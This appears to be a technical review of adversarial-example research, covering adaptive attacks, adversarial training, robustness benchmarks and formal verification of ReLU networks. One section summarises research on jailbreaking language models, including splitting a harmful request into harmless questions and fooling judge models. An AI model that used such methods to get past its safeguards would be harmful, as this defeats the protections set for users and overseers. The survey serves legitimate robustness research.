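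Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to cover a variety of ideas, so the sample is not random. But they report on every defence they initially selected. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other did not reply. The attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers.

Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others maximised a loss that could be high even when the network's label was correct, so an attack could reach the highest possible loss and still fail. Tramèr's group concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. It is therefore hard to judge how much a failed attack shows, since that depends on how well the attacker understood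 the defence, and the attacker is often the person who invented the defence.

### Adversarial training

Training on adversarial examples, the one approach that has lasted, goes back to their discovery. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST digits mixed with a constantly renewed pool of adversarial examples. Its test error on unaltered digits was below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with weight decay and about 1.3% for one trained with dropout. They reported no error rate for the network under attack, so the experiment showed better generalisation, not robustness.

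A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which generated adversarial examples quickly enough to make new ones at every training step. Their training loss gave equal weight to the original digit and its altered version. The error on unaltered digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and further adjustments, including a larger network, lowered it to 0.78%. The error on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the adversarial error at 86% to 90%, so the improvement came from choosing changes that increased the network's loss. However, the test used the same one-step attack as the training, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%.

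Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that a network can learn to resist that one-step attack and nothing else. When they trained with it at large perturbation sizes, the network had no robustness against attacks with several steps. They began instead from the worst-case version of the training objective, which as a formula is

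min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here S is the set of permitted perturbations, L is the loss, and E is the average over images x with labels y. If the value is close to zero, almost no permitted perturbation can fool the network.

To approximate the inner maximum, Mądry's group used projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the permitted distance of the image and repeats the step

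xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π moves the result back inside the limit if it has strayed out. Suppose each value may change by 8 brightness levels and a pixel starts at 100, so it may range from 92 to 108. If it has reached 107 and the next step adds 2, Π cuts the result from 109 to 108. Recomputing the gradient after every small step lets PGD follow a curved loss, which a single large step cannot do. Training then updates the weights on the altered images.

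On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 levels in L-infinity norm, the trained network had these accuracies:

| Attack | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8 |
| PGD, 7 steps, on a separately trained copy | 64.2 |

The network's accuracy fell as the search improved, from 56.1% against a one-step attack to 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. Each figure is therefore only an upper limit on its true robust accuracy. With ordinary training, the same design classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly, about eight points more than with adversarial training. On MNIST, where the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 98.8% without an attack and 89.3% against the strongest attack tried, which ran PGD for 100 steps from 20 starting points.

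Mądry and his co-authors write of "guaranteed" robustness, but the guarantee holds only if someone finds the true inner maximum. PGD finds a high loss, but the true maximum may be higher. As evidence that it usually isn't much higher, they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme values. They conjecture that no gradient-based attack will do much better. This is good evidence about gradient attacks, but they acknowledge that their experiments do not rule out isolated points with a much larger loss. All 100,000 searches could miss a narrow spike like the one in the brightness example.

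They also published their code and invited others to attack the networks. When Athalye's group tried, the CIFAR-10 network kept an accuracy of 47%, close to its designers' own figure. But in adversarial training, networks that were too small learned to give every image the same label, and training against L-infinity perturbations gives only limited protection under other norms. Adding another defence can also reduce robustness. The adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding kept only 30% accuracy, probably because the weak attack used in its training had not prepared it for a stronger one.

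### A common test

Comparing defences is difficult if every paper uses its own attack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that need no tuning. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that does not change when all scores are multiplied by the same number, so large scores cannot make its gradients vanish, as happened with defensive distillation. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients.

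An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 50 out of 100, and another fools images 31 to 80. Accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but 20% when both are counted. In practice, different attacks succeed on different images, and for some classifiers one attack fails badly while another works well.

*RobustBench* (2020) describes a public leaderboard of the same name that tests defences with AutoAttack in a standard way. By 2022 it covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Tramèr's group considered it essential to adapt attacks to each defence, which a fixed test cannot do. The leaderboard partly makes up for this by also listing the best known estimate of each model's accuracy under attack, which can be corrected when a stronger attack is found,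 but both figures remain upper limits on the true value.

RobustBench is still the most widely used robustness benchmark, but it doesn't list ordinary networks. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds them and finds that the newest robust models come closer to ordinary networks in accuracy on unaltered images than early ones did. The gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Some researchers argue that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable, while others argue that better training can reduce it. The smaller gap supports the second view but does not show that it can close completely.

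### Problems without a norm

Much of this research has since moved from image classifiers to large language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attack on an image classifier is limited to a small perturbation and succeeds if it produces a wrong label. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce harmful text despite its safeguards. The attacker can use any prompt, and people can disagree about whether the output is harmful.

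Automatic attacks are also weaker against language models. Text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker can't adjust it slightly along a gradient, and Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks by hand than automatic methods do. If so, a failed automatic attack is even weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier. Evaluations often use a second language model to judge the output, and that model can make mistakes or be fooled itself. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

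One objection Rando and his co-authors consider is that preventing a harmful output might be easier than classifying every image correctly, because the model should never produce that output in any context. They reply that there are many ways to express the same knowledge, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. They accept another objection in part, that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see little progress against the worst case. They argue from case studies and do not measure the rate of progress, so their paper supports its claim about difficulty better than the stronger claim in its full title that the field is making no progress.

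Some researchers call robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade, yet they recommend working on problems of this kind. Limiting the norm of a perturbation excludes most of what a real attacker could do, but it defines robustness precisely enough for researchers to compare defences and, for some networks, prove that no attack within the limit will succeed.

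## How did verification turn robustness into something to prove?

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a claim about it, and either proves the claim or finds an input that breaks it. For robustness, the usual claim is the one that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) define in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. A network N is δ-locally robust at an input x₀ if

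N(x) = N(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ,

where N(x) is the label that the network gives to x. The definition compares the network only with itself, so a network that misreads a digit can still be locally robust there. A proof also covers a single x₀ and need not hold for any other. And someone has to choose δ for each input, because an input close to the true border between two classes should tolerate less change than one far from it.

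In 2010, researchers could prove claims about networks with a handful of neurons. By 2017, they could do so for networks with 300 neurons, still far fewer than AlexNet's 650,000.

### A proof by hand

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. The Lipschitz bound that Szegedy's group computed in 2013 is sound but not complete, because it gives no answer when δ is larger than the guaranteed radius.

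A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how a complete method works:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

The claim to prove is that y stays below 1.5. The simplest approach, interval arithmetic, carries ranges of values through the network. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. Interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs separately, so it cannot rule out y = 2, even though x would have to be 1 and −1 at once.

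We can check the claim by splitting on the sign of x. If x is zero or more, the first ReLU outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or less, y = −x, which is also at most 1. These two short calculations cover all of the infinitely many inputs, so they prove that y never exceeds 1. If the claim had been that y stays below 0.9, the first case would have given a counterexample, x = 1.

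The same method works for any ReLU network. A ReLU is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it outputs zero. Once a verifier assumes a phase for every ReLU, the whole network is a weighted sum, and the search for a counterexample becomes a linear program, a problem with only linear conditions. A computer can solve each linear program quickly, but n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of phases. For n = 300 that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a computer that checked a billion combinations per second would need more than 10⁷³ years. Most early research on verification was about how to avoid checking every combination.

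### Before adversarial examples had a name

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published an early verifier in 2010, three years before Szegedy's group reported adversarial examples. Their networks used sigmoid neurons instead of ReLUs. They replaced each sigmoid with a piecewise linear approximation and passed the result to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a general-purpose program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical combination of conditions. When the solver found a counterexample that broke the claim only in the approximation, they refined the approximation and tried again.

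The networks were tiny. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) puts their size at six nodes, and *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that Pulina and Tacchella could handle at most 20 hidden nodes in a 2012 follow-up paper. According to Ehlers, another group extended a state-of-the-art solver for the purpose but still found a pendulum controller with 26 nodes challenging in 2015.

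### One linear piece at a time

In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) used linear programming to try to measure the distance, in L-infinity norm, from an image to the nearest adversarial example for an image classifier. They wrote the network as a set of conditions in which each ReLU could be either active or inactive, then fixed every ReLU in the phase it has for the original image. This leaves a single linear program, which covers only the region around the image where no ReLU changes phase.

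The program finds the nearest adversarial example in that region, if there is one, but a nearer one may lie outside. Suppose x in the hand-worked example ranges only from −1 to 0.5, and the search starts from x = 0.1. The search covers the inputs from 0 to 0.5 and finds no y above 0.5, although y reaches 1 at x = −1. The measured distance is therefore an upper limit on robustness, as with an attack, and Bastani and colleagues did not prove that any network was robust. To save time, they also searched only for adversarial examples that would receive the label the network ranked second for the original input.

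Their search was nevertheless much better than the attacks of the time. They tested a version of LeNet with ReLUs on MNIST and allowed each pixel to change by up to 20 of the 255 brightness levels. The fast gradient sign method found an adversarial example for one of the 10,000 test digits. The table gives the percentage of digits for which two stronger searches, the L-BFGS attack of 2013 and the linear program, found an adversarial example. It covers the original network and two versions trained for two more rounds on adversarial examples.

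| Network | Accuracy, % | Fooled by L-BFGS, % | Fooled by linear program, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.08 | 1.32 | 7.15 |
| Further trained on L-BFGS examples | 99.15 | 0.99 | 6.97 |
| Further trained on linear-program examples | 99.23 | 1.12 | 5.03 |

Training on L-BFGS examples cut the L-BFGS attack's success by a quarter but hardly changed the result of the linear program. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the network had overfitted to one method of attack. Two years later, Athalye's group found the same kind of weakness in published defences. The linear program took about 1.5 seconds per digit. For a 23-layer CIFAR-10 network, it took 10 to 15 seconds per image and found adversarial examples for 61.5% of the test images. Further training lowered this only to 59.6%.

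### Searching a finite grid

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, aimed for a guarantee on networks of realistic size. Their tool, DLV, replaces the infinitely many points around an image with a finite set. The user or an automatic rule defines a region around the image and a set of small steps, called manipulations. An SMT solver checks whether any sequence of these steps inside the region changes the label. DLV works through the network layer by layer, using increasingly fine steps, which it can apply to the outputs of a hidden layer as well as to pixels.

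If the steps are small enough that no input with a different label can lie between two neighbouring points that share a label, the search is exhaustive. Huang and colleagues prove this, but acknowledge that finding such steps is not practical for a real network. Larger steps can miss these inputs. In one of their demonstrations, a small network sorted points in a plane into those above and below a curve. DLV checked nine points, one unit apart, and reported that the region was safe, although it contained inputs with the other label. DLV found one of them when it went on to search the first hidden layer.

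For images, DLV also varied only some of a layer's values. On an MNIST network with 600,810 weights, it could usually change the label by altering at most 100 of the 21,632 values in the first layer. When limited to 40 values, it checked the whole network and reported the images safe. The largest network was VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights. After 6,346 changes in the second layer, VGG16 classified one street sign as a bird house. DLV reported another sign safe for 20,000 changes, but the layer has 3.2 million values, so the search left more than 99% of them unchanged.

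"Safe" therefore meant that no combination of the chosen steps on the chosen values changed the label. This is a stronger result than a failed gradient attack, because the search covers a defined set completely, but it does not prove local robustness. Katz and colleagues object that the method's proofs hold only if the finite set represents the infinite region correctly, and that irregularities could lie between the points.

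### Ruling out many cases at once

Two verifiers of 2017 handled the continuous region exactly and tried to avoid most of the 2ⁿ cases. Ehlers built one of them, called Planet, around a linear approximation of the whole network. Let c be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU and d its output, and suppose c is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Three linear conditions then hold whichever phase the ReLU is in:

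d ≥ 0, d ≥ c, and d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l).

They enclose a triangle on a graph of d against c, and this triangle contains the bent line of the ReLU. In the hand-worked example, l is −1 and u is 1 for both ReLUs, so the outputs are at most (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. These limits add up to 1, so the approximation proves without splitting that y never exceeds 1. This works because both limits are expressed in terms of the x that the two ReLUs share.

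In larger networks the triangles are usually too loose, so Planet has to split the problem into cases. A SAT solver, which handles only true-or-false variables, chooses the ReLUs' phases one by one. Before each new choice, a linear program checks whether the approximation still allows a counterexample. If the program has no solution after the solver has fixed three of 300 ReLUs, no choice for the other 297 can produce a counterexample, which rules out an eighth of all the combinations. Planet also looks for a smaller group of phases that already conflict, and records it so that the solver never tries that group again.

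Planet handles max-pooling directly, which Ehlers considered important for image networks. Ehlers tested it on collision avoidance and handwritten digits, and reported that the approximation and the other components together made verification much faster. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) finds Planet's approximation tighter than the one in Reluplex, the other verifier of 2017, but notes that Planet has no rule for deciding which ReLU to split first.

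### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, the standard method for solving linear programs. Simplex gives every variable a value and then repairs violated conditions one at a time, until all of them hold or it can show that no repair is possible. It can't handle a ReLU, which is not linear, so Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for the input sum and one for the output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from what the ReLU would produce for that input.

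Katz and colleagues illustrate this with equations that describe the same small network as the hand-worked example. With these equations, the output y equals the input x only when x is not negative. They write that the two are always equal, which holds in their example because x stays between 0 and 1. They ask whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1. If a and A are the first ReLU's input and output, and b and B are the second's, then a = x, b = −x and y = A + B. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero.

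| Repair | x | a | A | b | B | y | Condition now violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is at least 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y = A + B |
| Raise A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A = ReLU(a) |
| Raise a | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a = x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b = −x |
| Lower b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

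The answer is yes, with x = 0.5, and Reluplex never had to assume a phase for either ReLU.

Proving that something is impossible relies more on tightening the limits on each variable. To prove that y stays below 1.5, a verifier searches for an input that makes y at least 1.5. Neither ReLU can output more than 1, so each would have to output at least 0.5. A ReLU with a positive output is active, so its output equals its input, and x and −x would both have to be at least 0.5. They can't both be positive, so the claim holds, again without a split.

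Reluplex splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. Each split sets new limits, which often fix the phases of other ReLUs. In their tests, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest. When a contradiction depends only on an early split, Reluplex can undo that split and the later ones together. In the worst case it tries every combination of phases, so it always reaches an answer eventually.

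Katz and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete. Their program gives a slightly weaker guarantee because it uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results. Exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. The program measures the accumulated error every 5,000 basic steps of the simplex algorithm and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds 0.000001. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness.

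### Why some networks will always be hard

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but a fast method for finding a counterexample whenever one exists would also give fast solutions to a large family of famously hard problems. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

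The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has variables that are true (1) or false (0), and clauses of three items each, where an item is a variable or its opposite. At least one item in every clause must be true. For a clause with items q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

A clause equals 0 if all three of its items are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. The opposite of an item x is 1 − x. The network's output is the sum of all the clauses, so it can equal the number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

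This works if every input is exactly 0 or 1, but a network's inputs can also take any value in between. Katz and colleagues add another piece to keep each input near 0 or 1. The printed version fails to do this because it outputs zero for all the values in the middle, and their condition allows zero. The error is easy to repair, so the result still holds. For x between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, so requiring it to be zero leaves only 0 and 1.

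NP-completeness is a statement about the hardest cases. A particular trained network may be much easier to verify than its size suggests.

### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

Reluplex was tested mainly on ACAS Xu, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to advise unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 neural networks could replace the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and both aircraft's speeds). It scores five possible advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

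Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests cannot rule out a fault in an encounter that was not simulated. Katz and colleagues instead stated ten properties and searched for inputs that would violate them. The hours in the table are totals over the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Hours |
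|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 109.6 |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never clear of conflict | 42 | proved | 3.5 |
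| 5. Intruder near and coming from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | not given |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | refuted | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 27.7 |
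| 10. Intruder far away after strong left: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Reluplex checked 171 combinations of network and property. It proved the property in 130 cases, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time in five. Of the refutations, 35 were of property 2, and the behaviour they revealed turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. The other refutation, of property 8, showed a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table. The discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and Katz and colleagues planned to have the network retrained.

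Proving property 1 took an average of about 37,000 splits per network, a tiny fraction of 2³⁰⁰. Katz and colleagues also gave five general-purpose solvers eight simpler problems about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. Two solvers solved none, two solved two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three but ran out of time whenever it had to split. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each.

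Each proof applies only to the situation its property describes. Property 3, for example, covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead. Each property also concerns a single piece of advice at a single moment, so proving all ten would not prove that two aircraft following the advice stay apart.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one of the networks, at five arbitrary points. At the first point, Reluplex found a counterexample within a distance of δ = 0.05 in 24 seconds and proved robustness for δ = 0.025 in about ten minutes. At the fifth, it proved robustness for every δ tried, taking 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and four hours for δ = 0.1, because fewer ReLUs stay in one phase over a larger region.

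A stronger property, global robustness, requires that any two inputs within δ of each other, anywhere in a chosen domain, receive nearly the same scores. Checking it doesn't require choosing individual points, but a verifier has to encode two copies of the network, one for each input, and can fix fewer ReLUs as active or inactive in advance. In 2017 Reluplex could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

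### The distance to AlexNet

With 300 ReLUs, the ACAS Xu networks were 15 times the size of Pulina and Tacchella's largest. AlexNet has about 2,200 times as many neurons as an ACAS Xu network and takes 150,528 inputs instead of five. If each of its 650,000 neurons is treated as a ReLU that is either active or inactive, there are 2 to the power of 650,000 possible cases, a number with 195,670 digits. Reluplex never had to check close to all the cases, so this number does not measure how long a proof would take, but it gives some idea of how many a verifier would have to rule out. Huang and colleagues doubted that the method could scale to practical networks and noted that even an MNIST classifier could have 630,016 ReLUs.

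Researchers tested the large image networks of the time with attacks and partial searches. They had complete proofs only for small networks, most of which did not process images. Later verifiers have narrowed this gap.

### Measuring what adversarial training had gained

A complete verifier can also measure robustness exactly. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex to find the smallest change to an image that makes a network give it a chosen wrong label. They started from an adversarial example made with Carlini and Wagner's attack. If its distance from the original image was 0.042, for example, they used Reluplex to check whether another existed within 0.021. If one did, its distance became the new upper limit, and if none did, 0.021 became the lower limit. Repeatedly halving the gap brings the limits within 0.001 of each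 other after about six checks.

The classifier had to be small, with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, and was 97% accurate on MNIST. Carlini and colleagues took ten test digits and all nine wrong labels for each, which gave 90 searches per network. They ran the searches on an ordinary network and on one trained with the adversarial training method of Mądry's group. The table gives average L-infinity distances for pixel values between 0 and 1.

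| Network and searches | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Smallest distance found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 38 completed searches | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Ordinary, all 90 | 0.063 | 0.061 |
| Adversarially trained, 81 completed searches | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Adversarially trained, all 90 | 0.219 | 0.203 |

In the completed searches, the attack's distances were on average about 12% from the true minimum for both networks, although in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller. In those cases, gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and stopped at a nearby dip in the loss. The small average gap gives some support to the conjecture by Mądry's group that gradient attacks find nearly the worst perturbation.

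Reluplex finished on both networks for 35 of the searches, so those results are directly comparable. Adversarial training raised the average smallest distance from 0.039 to 0.165, or from about 10 brightness levels to 42. This is an increase of 323%; the paper reports 423%, which is the ratio of the two distances written as a percentage. In 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training made the network less robust, by an average of 12.8%.

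Carlini and colleagues conclude that the defence raised robustness against "all future attacks", at least on small networks. That is right for those 35 combinations of digit and label, within the limits of Reluplex's arithmetic, and no earlier test of an empirical defence had shown as much. The factor of 4.2 is less certain as a general figure because, judging by the first two rows of the table, Reluplex mostly completed the searches in which the ordinary network's adversarial examples were close to the original images. Over all 90 searches, the ratio is about 3.3, though many of the distances used to calculate it are only upper limits.

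*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, calls this the first serious calculation of a classifier's exact robustness, but says the method is slow and does not scale to large networks. Whether a search finished also seemed to depend on how the network was trained. Reluplex completed 81 of the 90 searches on the adversarially trained network but only 38 on an ordinary network with the same design. Carlini and colleagues suspected that the adversarially trained network relied less on ReLUs changing phase. They counted the phase changes between each digit and its adversarial example, found no significant difference between the two networks, and left the question open.

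## How far can image and speech networks be verified today?

In 2016, researchers could search only a small part of the possible changes to inputs of VGG16, a large ImageNet classifier. Ten years later, a verifier proved 18 claims about the same network, some of which cover changes to all 150,528 input values. VGG16 has more than twice as many weights as AlexNet and takes inputs of the same size, so verifiers can now prove some claims about the kind of network that Szegedy's group attacked in 2013. Most proofs still concern smaller networks, many of them trained to be easy to verify, which makes them less accurate. For speech, verifiers have proved claims about classifiers that recognise one word at a time. There seems to be no published proof for a complete speech recogniser.

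### Bounds first, splits where needed

Reluplex relied on linear programming, which becomes slow for networks with millions of weights. The most successful verifiers now mainly use a faster method, linear bound propagation. It replaces each ReLU with one straight line below it and one above it, then substitutes these lines layer by layer to bound the scores in terms of the input. CROWN, which appeared in 2018, is the best-known version. Its calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which suit GPUs.

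As an example, take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, in which the correct label leads its rival by

lead = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1.

The lead is never less than 0.1, but the verifier has to prove that it stays positive. It needs a line below the first ReLU and a line above the second. Any line αx with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU(x). The second ReLU outputs 0 at x = −1 and 0.5 at x = 1, and the line joining these points, 0.25(x + 1), lies on or above it. Substituting both lines gives

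lead ≥ αx − 0.25(x + 1) + 0.1 = (α − 0.25)x − 0.15.

The smallest value of this bound is −0.9 for α = 1, −0.4 for α = 0 and −0.15 for α = 0.25. The bound depends heavily on the slope, and a later version, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. But even the best slope here gives a negative bound, so the verifier has to split the problem.

If x is zero or more, the first ReLU outputs exactly x. The second ReLU's input now lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the line that bounds its output from above becomes 0.5x. The lead is then at least 0.5x + 0.1, which is never below 0.1. If x is zero or less, both ReLUs output 0 and the lead is 0.1. Splitting a problem into cases and bounding each one is called branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of unsettled cases and splits only those whose bound is still too low. A GPU can process many cases at once.

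In a deep network, a split usually fixes the sign of a weighted sum somewhere in the middle, which does not translate into a simple range for the input. β-CROWN builds this condition into the bound. In the case where x ≥ 0, subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the bound, so

lead ≥ 0.5x + 0.1 − βx

is also valid. With β = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.1 for every x, even if the verifier still lets x run down to −1 in this last step.

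### Training a network for proof

A network's weights affect how loose the bounds are, so training can make it easier to verify. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2018), Eric Wong and Zico Kolter used a linear relaxation to calculate an upper limit on the loss that any permitted perturbation could cause, then trained the network to reduce this limit. Their MNIST classifier provably had an error below 5.8% against every perturbation with an L-infinity norm of up to 0.1.

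Adversarial training reduces the loss on the inputs that PGD finds. That loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a network can do well against PGD and still be hard to verify.

Sven Gowal and colleagues showed in 2018 that plain interval arithmetic can also work for certified training. Its bounds are usually too loose to prove anything about an ordinary deep network, but they are very cheap to compute, and a network trained on them learns weights that keep them tight. A more recent method, MTL-IBP, combines both kinds of training:

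loss = (1 − α) × loss under attack + α × upper limit from intervals,

where α is now a weight between 0 and 1. A larger α tends to make the network easier to verify but less accurate.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP, which it describes as state of the art. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines the techniques above, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

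| Images and L-infinity limit | Network | Accuracy, % | Certified accuracy, % | No answer in time, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7 | 34.6 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9 | 28.4 | 4.0 |

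The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of 2017 classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Another network has a certified accuracy of 35.5%, which holds against every attack within that limit, but it misclassifies more than two-fifths of unaltered images. Few people would accept that trade-off unless attacks were common or mistakes under attack had very serious consequences.

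The images on which the verifier ran out of time also make some comparisons uncertain. At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one. If both networks were robust on all of their unresolved images, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The verifier's speed may therefore account for the apparent difference in robustness.

### What the 2026 competition found

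VNN-COMP is a yearly contest in which the organisers run every verifier on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in an extended track. The 2026 contest had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones.

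The regular track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the problems came from one benchmark with very small networks that classify sentences, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. It solved 91% of the rest.

The table gives its results on the collision-avoidance networks that Reluplex made famous and on several image benchmarks. Where the time limit varied or the organisers gave only a total, it shows the average.

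| Networks | Weights | Problems | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, about 20 layers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, about 20 layers | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| The six networks with certified training | not given | 60 | 6 min | 27 | 11 | 22 |
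| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification has become much faster, as results on the ACAS Xu networks show. In 2017, Reluplex spent more than 100 hours on property 1 and could not settle four of the 45 networks. In the 2026 results, the tool PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 problems, which appear to test the same property on all 45 networks. Part of the gain comes from better hardware, since Reluplex did not use a GPU.

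Verifiers still rely heavily on splitting for ACAS Xu. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties. On a malware benchmark with networks of up to 1.5 million weights, it proved 120 of 121, so network size alone is evidently a poor guide to how hard a proof will be.

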